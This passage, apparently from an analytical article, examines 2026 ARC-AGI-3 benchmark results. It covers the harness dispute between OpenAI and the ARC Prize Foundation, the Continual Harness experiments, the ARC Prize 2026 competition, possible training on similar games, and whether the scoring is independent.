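| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3 | 100 |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and most of the later figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the 97.7% for Fable 5.2 without naming a harness, but that score must come from the Provider Adapter because the model scored 81.2% with the standard harness.

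Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different harnesses, and that the fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%. That is still a gain of 54.9 percentage points in two months.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. The Foundation had expected AI to keep needing more exploration than people even after it could finish the games. But the Foundation counts only moves in the game, which gives an advantage to players who think for a long time before each move. Astra could do this, while the human testers had about 20 minutes per game and nowhere to take notes.

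Success on the older ARC puzzles did not guarantee success on the games. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. In the autumn, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, had similar scores on ARC-AGI-2 (84% and 82%), but ARC Prize lists them at 72% and 3% on ARC-AGI-3. Some of that difference may come from the harness, which the list does not specify. The same organisation designed both benchmarks, and both use coloured grids, so one might have expected more of the skill to carry over.

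### The harness dispute

At launch, the Foundation planned to test every model with the same minimal setup and a short prompt that began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It wanted to measure the model's intelligence without counting whatever people had built into a harness. To show how misleading a harness could be, it released one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human players' moves.

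It had also asked researchers to build more general harnesses around three of the public games, then tested them on the other public games, which the researchers had not seen. A team at Duke University built a harness that lets the model write Python code to search the record of its moves. This harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, TR87, but left it at 0% in another, BP35.

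Neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers had worked with, so the Duke harness transferred to one unfamiliar game but not to another. This does not quite support the Foundation's conclusion that the example is clear evidence that a harness's success on games its designers have seen does not carry over to unseen ones. The result is better evidence for the Foundation's other conclusion, that the model could perceive the grids perfectly well, since it could hardly have scored 97.1% otherwise.

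In July, OpenAI argued that the minimal setup was distorting the scores. The official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the thinking behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history could hold about 42 screens. People need about 50 actions for one level of the public game vc33, so a model that played equally well would have lost the record of its first moves before finishing the level.

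OpenAI changed two settings in its programming interface. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text as before. The company uses the same settings in ChatGPT and Codex.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who co-founded the Foundation, responded that he accepted general-purpose settings that nobody had developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that any customer could use. He ruled out harnesses that people had custom-made for the benchmark or that contained knowledge of its format. Chollet conceded that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal, but thought this acceptable if testers reported the settings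 and the cost. The interface the Foundation used for OpenAI's model in the July comparison may have lacked features that Anthropic's offered, which would have made that comparison unequal already.

Chollet's distinction is sensible for judging transfer. Retained reasoning is as useful for a long chemistry project as for a game, so turning it on doesn't tailor the system to one domain. It also makes the test more like the one people took, since human testers could remember their earlier thinking. Astra's 99.9% is therefore the more relevant score for a claim about the system customers use. The 62.7% score is narrower, measuring how well the model performs when its own notes are its only memory.

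How long Astra was set to reason affected its score much less than the harness did. ARC Prize tested six levels of reasoning effort. With the Provider Adapter, scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, and the lowest was with extra reasoning turned off. With the standard harness, they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. The highest-scoring run with the Provider Adapter also cost less than the highest-scoring run with the standard harness, at $18,817 compared with $26,098.

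But the new settings do not explain most of the rise since July, because the newer model scored much higher under both setups. With the standard harness, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% with Astra. With retained reasoning and compaction, it rose from 38.3% to 99.9%, although the 38.3% is for the public games and the 99.9% is for the semi-private ones.

### Continual Harness

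A harness can also adapt itself to a game, which makes it harder to classify. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes one that starts with very little information and lets the model improve the harness during play, without changing the model's weights. The model can rewrite its own prompt, store facts and guesses, save short programs as reusable skills, and create helper agents for particular jobs. A separate step called the Refiner periodically rereads the record of play and corrects all of these.

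Karten's team first used the harness on two Pokémon games. They then ran it once on each of the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as the model. For comparison, they ran the same model with similar prompts in Hermes, another harness that can save skills.

| | Continual Harness | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 20.5% | 8.3% |
| Levels completed | 64 | 70 |
| Actions on completed levels, compared with people | 1.5 times as many | 15.3 times as many |
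| Cost | $774 | $5,674 |

Continual Harness finished fewer levels than Hermes but scored more than twice as high because it wasted fewer moves. Saved skills produced 62% of its actions. Hermes often wrote useful programs too, but it rarely saved them, so it had to write similar ones again.

The difference in actions is partly due to the stopping rules. Karten's team ended a Continual Harness game once it had used five times the human number of actions on a level, so Continual Harness could never have finished a level with 15 times as many. They let Hermes continue for up to 10,000 actions. This difference in rules should have had little effect on the scores, because a level that takes more than five times the human number of actions scores less than 4%.

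This is fairly good evidence that the harness transfers from Pokémon to other games, although Karten's team partly redesigned it for ARC-AGI-3. They changed when the harness rebuilds its prompt, made the Refiner run whenever the model finished a level or lost, and added a confidence rating to each stored fact. None of these changes includes advice about a particular game, but the team made them for this benchmark, so the harness is not clearly on the permitted side of Chollet's line. Running the unmodified version on the same games would show how much the changes contributed.

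### The 2026 competition

The Foundation's annual competition allows the preparation that the Foundation tries to prevent on its main leaderboard. The rules of ARC Prize 2026 required teams to publish their code, and their systems ran without internet access, which ruled out models such as GPT and Claude. The organisers announced the results on 4 December.

Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. The Fields Model Initiative, an Austrian research group, came second among 4,923 teams. Its press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, lists its score as 71.16% and that of NVIDIA's third-place team as 59.30%. Nobody won the track's $700,000 grand prize.

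Tufa Labs had also won a small preview contest in August 2025, scoring 12.58% on three hidden games. That entry used a network trained to predict which actions would change the screen, and explored each game until it happened to win. By June 2026, according to ARC Prize, the team had moved to a small open-source language model that plays by writing and running Python code.

The winning score is good evidence that a system can transfer from the public games to hidden games of a different kind. But ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes competition systems as purpose-built, and such a system may be useless for anything else. The result also weakens the case that any high ARC-AGI-3 score shows general ability, because an offline system with strict computing limits reached 72.56% through specialised preparation, and a large commercial model could have gained from such preparation too.

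### Could the companies have trained for it?

Neither harness used in Astra's official runs included advice on how to play, so nobody had to redesign anything by hand for them. Extra training is a more plausible explanation for part of the rise. As with the earlier ARC puzzles, a developer could train a model on thousands of generated games in the same format. This should work less well here, because the private games differ from the public ones, but a model that had practised on 10,000 strange games would probably still be better at working out the rules of a new one.

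ARC Prize's analysis of Astra does not discuss the model's training data, so it leaves open whether OpenAI trained Astra on similar games. If it did, Astra's score would still show that the model can learn new games, but it would be much weaker evidence about domains where the model had no such training.

The dates do not rule out the possibility that scores rose because developers became more familiar with the games. The private games were secret, so nobody could fit a model to them, and each model's weights were fixed during its test. But the format was public, and the Foundation released three games in July 2025 and the full public set of 25 in March 2026. The models that scored below 1% at launch were finished before most of the public games came out, whereas OpenAI had more than five months between the launch and Astra's release. In Chollet's terms, the early scores are therefore closer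 to measuring developer-aware generalization than the later ones are.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all passed 97% on ARC-AGI-3 within ten weeks of one another. The timing could mean that their models reached a similar level of general ability at about the same time, or that all three companies started training on games once the benchmark became prominent.

Other tests of Astra had mixed results. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on a broad index of benchmarks from the testing company Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced. A model that had improved at everything should have scored higher. But Artificial Analysis also found clear gains on long office-type projects, which, like the games, require a model to keep track of what it has done. Astra may have improved at long tasks in general, which would help it with the games even without training on them.

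Astra's notes show that it was learning during play. In one game, it recorded in shorthand which cells to click to lengthen, shorten or rotate each part of a mechanism, then used the same shorthand to write out its plan. In separate runs with a more advanced harness called PRO-LONG, which lets the model run code, Astra wrote its own software for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, added the rules of combat, and later modelled the guards' patrols. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened. The system did this customisation itself, which counts in favour of the method. But this doesn't show whether Astra had trained on similar games, since a model that had practised on thousands of them might take the same sort of notes.

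### One domain or many?

The rules and goals vary widely between games, and the designers used a program-length test to reject games that were too alike. But every game has the same kind of screen, a similar set of actions and a series of levels to win, so the 135 games count as a single domain. A perfect score on 55 of them is excellent evidence that a method will do well on another, but as evidence about unfamiliar domains in general, it is closer to one success than to 55.

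That one success is more informative than a high score on a typical benchmark because the player had to discover the goal. An ARC-AGI-3 player starts with no stated goal or scorer, and can waste hundreds of moves on the wrong objective, as GPT-5.5 did when it treated the game as Breakout.

People still supplied part of the problem formulation. They told the model in the prompt that it was playing a game and should try to win, and the model could see which level it had reached, which indicated when it had done something right. A designer also chose a definite goal for each game. The player has to find that goal but never has to decide what would be worth achieving, which is a large part of formulating a research problem. ARC Prize describes the goals as closed-ended and says it is not claiming that Astra has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to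 learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

### How independent is the scoring?

The ARC Prize Foundation wrote the games, runs the tests and publishes recordings of the models' play. Models are not told how the scoring works and never see their scores, so they cannot optimise for them during a test. AI companies donate money and computing to the Foundation, but in its *Official Testing Policy* it promises that donors get no access to private games and no influence over what it publishes. An outside panel of three academics, including Melanie Mitchell, reviews its methods.

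Under the policy, the Foundation reports a single run for each setting, so small differences such as 98.6% against 99.9% may be due to chance. It also sets a maximum of $10,000 per run, which all 12 of Astra's published runs exceeded. A model held to that limit might have scored lower.

Leaks are a more serious concern. To test a commercial model, the Foundation has to send the semi-private games to the company's servers. It requires the company not to keep the data, but acknowledges that some could leak over time. It lists 19 ARC-AGI-3 results between July and November alone, so the games have passed through many companies' systems. There is no sign that any of the games leaked.

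As one safeguard, the Foundation compares each model's scores on the public and semi-private games, because an unexpected gap could reveal overfitting or a leak. This works only if the Foundation knows which set is harder, and its documents contradict each other on that point. In its April report, the Foundation called the public games easier for both people and AI. In its later policy, it calls them harder, without explaining the change, and expects scores on the two sets to be within 15 points of each other.

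Suppose a model scores 60% on the public games and 72% on the semi-private ones. This would be suspicious under the April account, because the semi-private games should be harder and the model should never have seen them, but it would be normal under the later policy. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores with the official harness, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, fit the April account better, though the ranking of the two sets could differ for stronger models.

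The comparison becomes uninformative as models approach 100% on both sets. The 55 fully private games would be a better check, because the Foundation does not send them to the companies' servers in its routine tests. But it uses them for the competition, where systems must run offline, so none of the commercial models in the table could take part.
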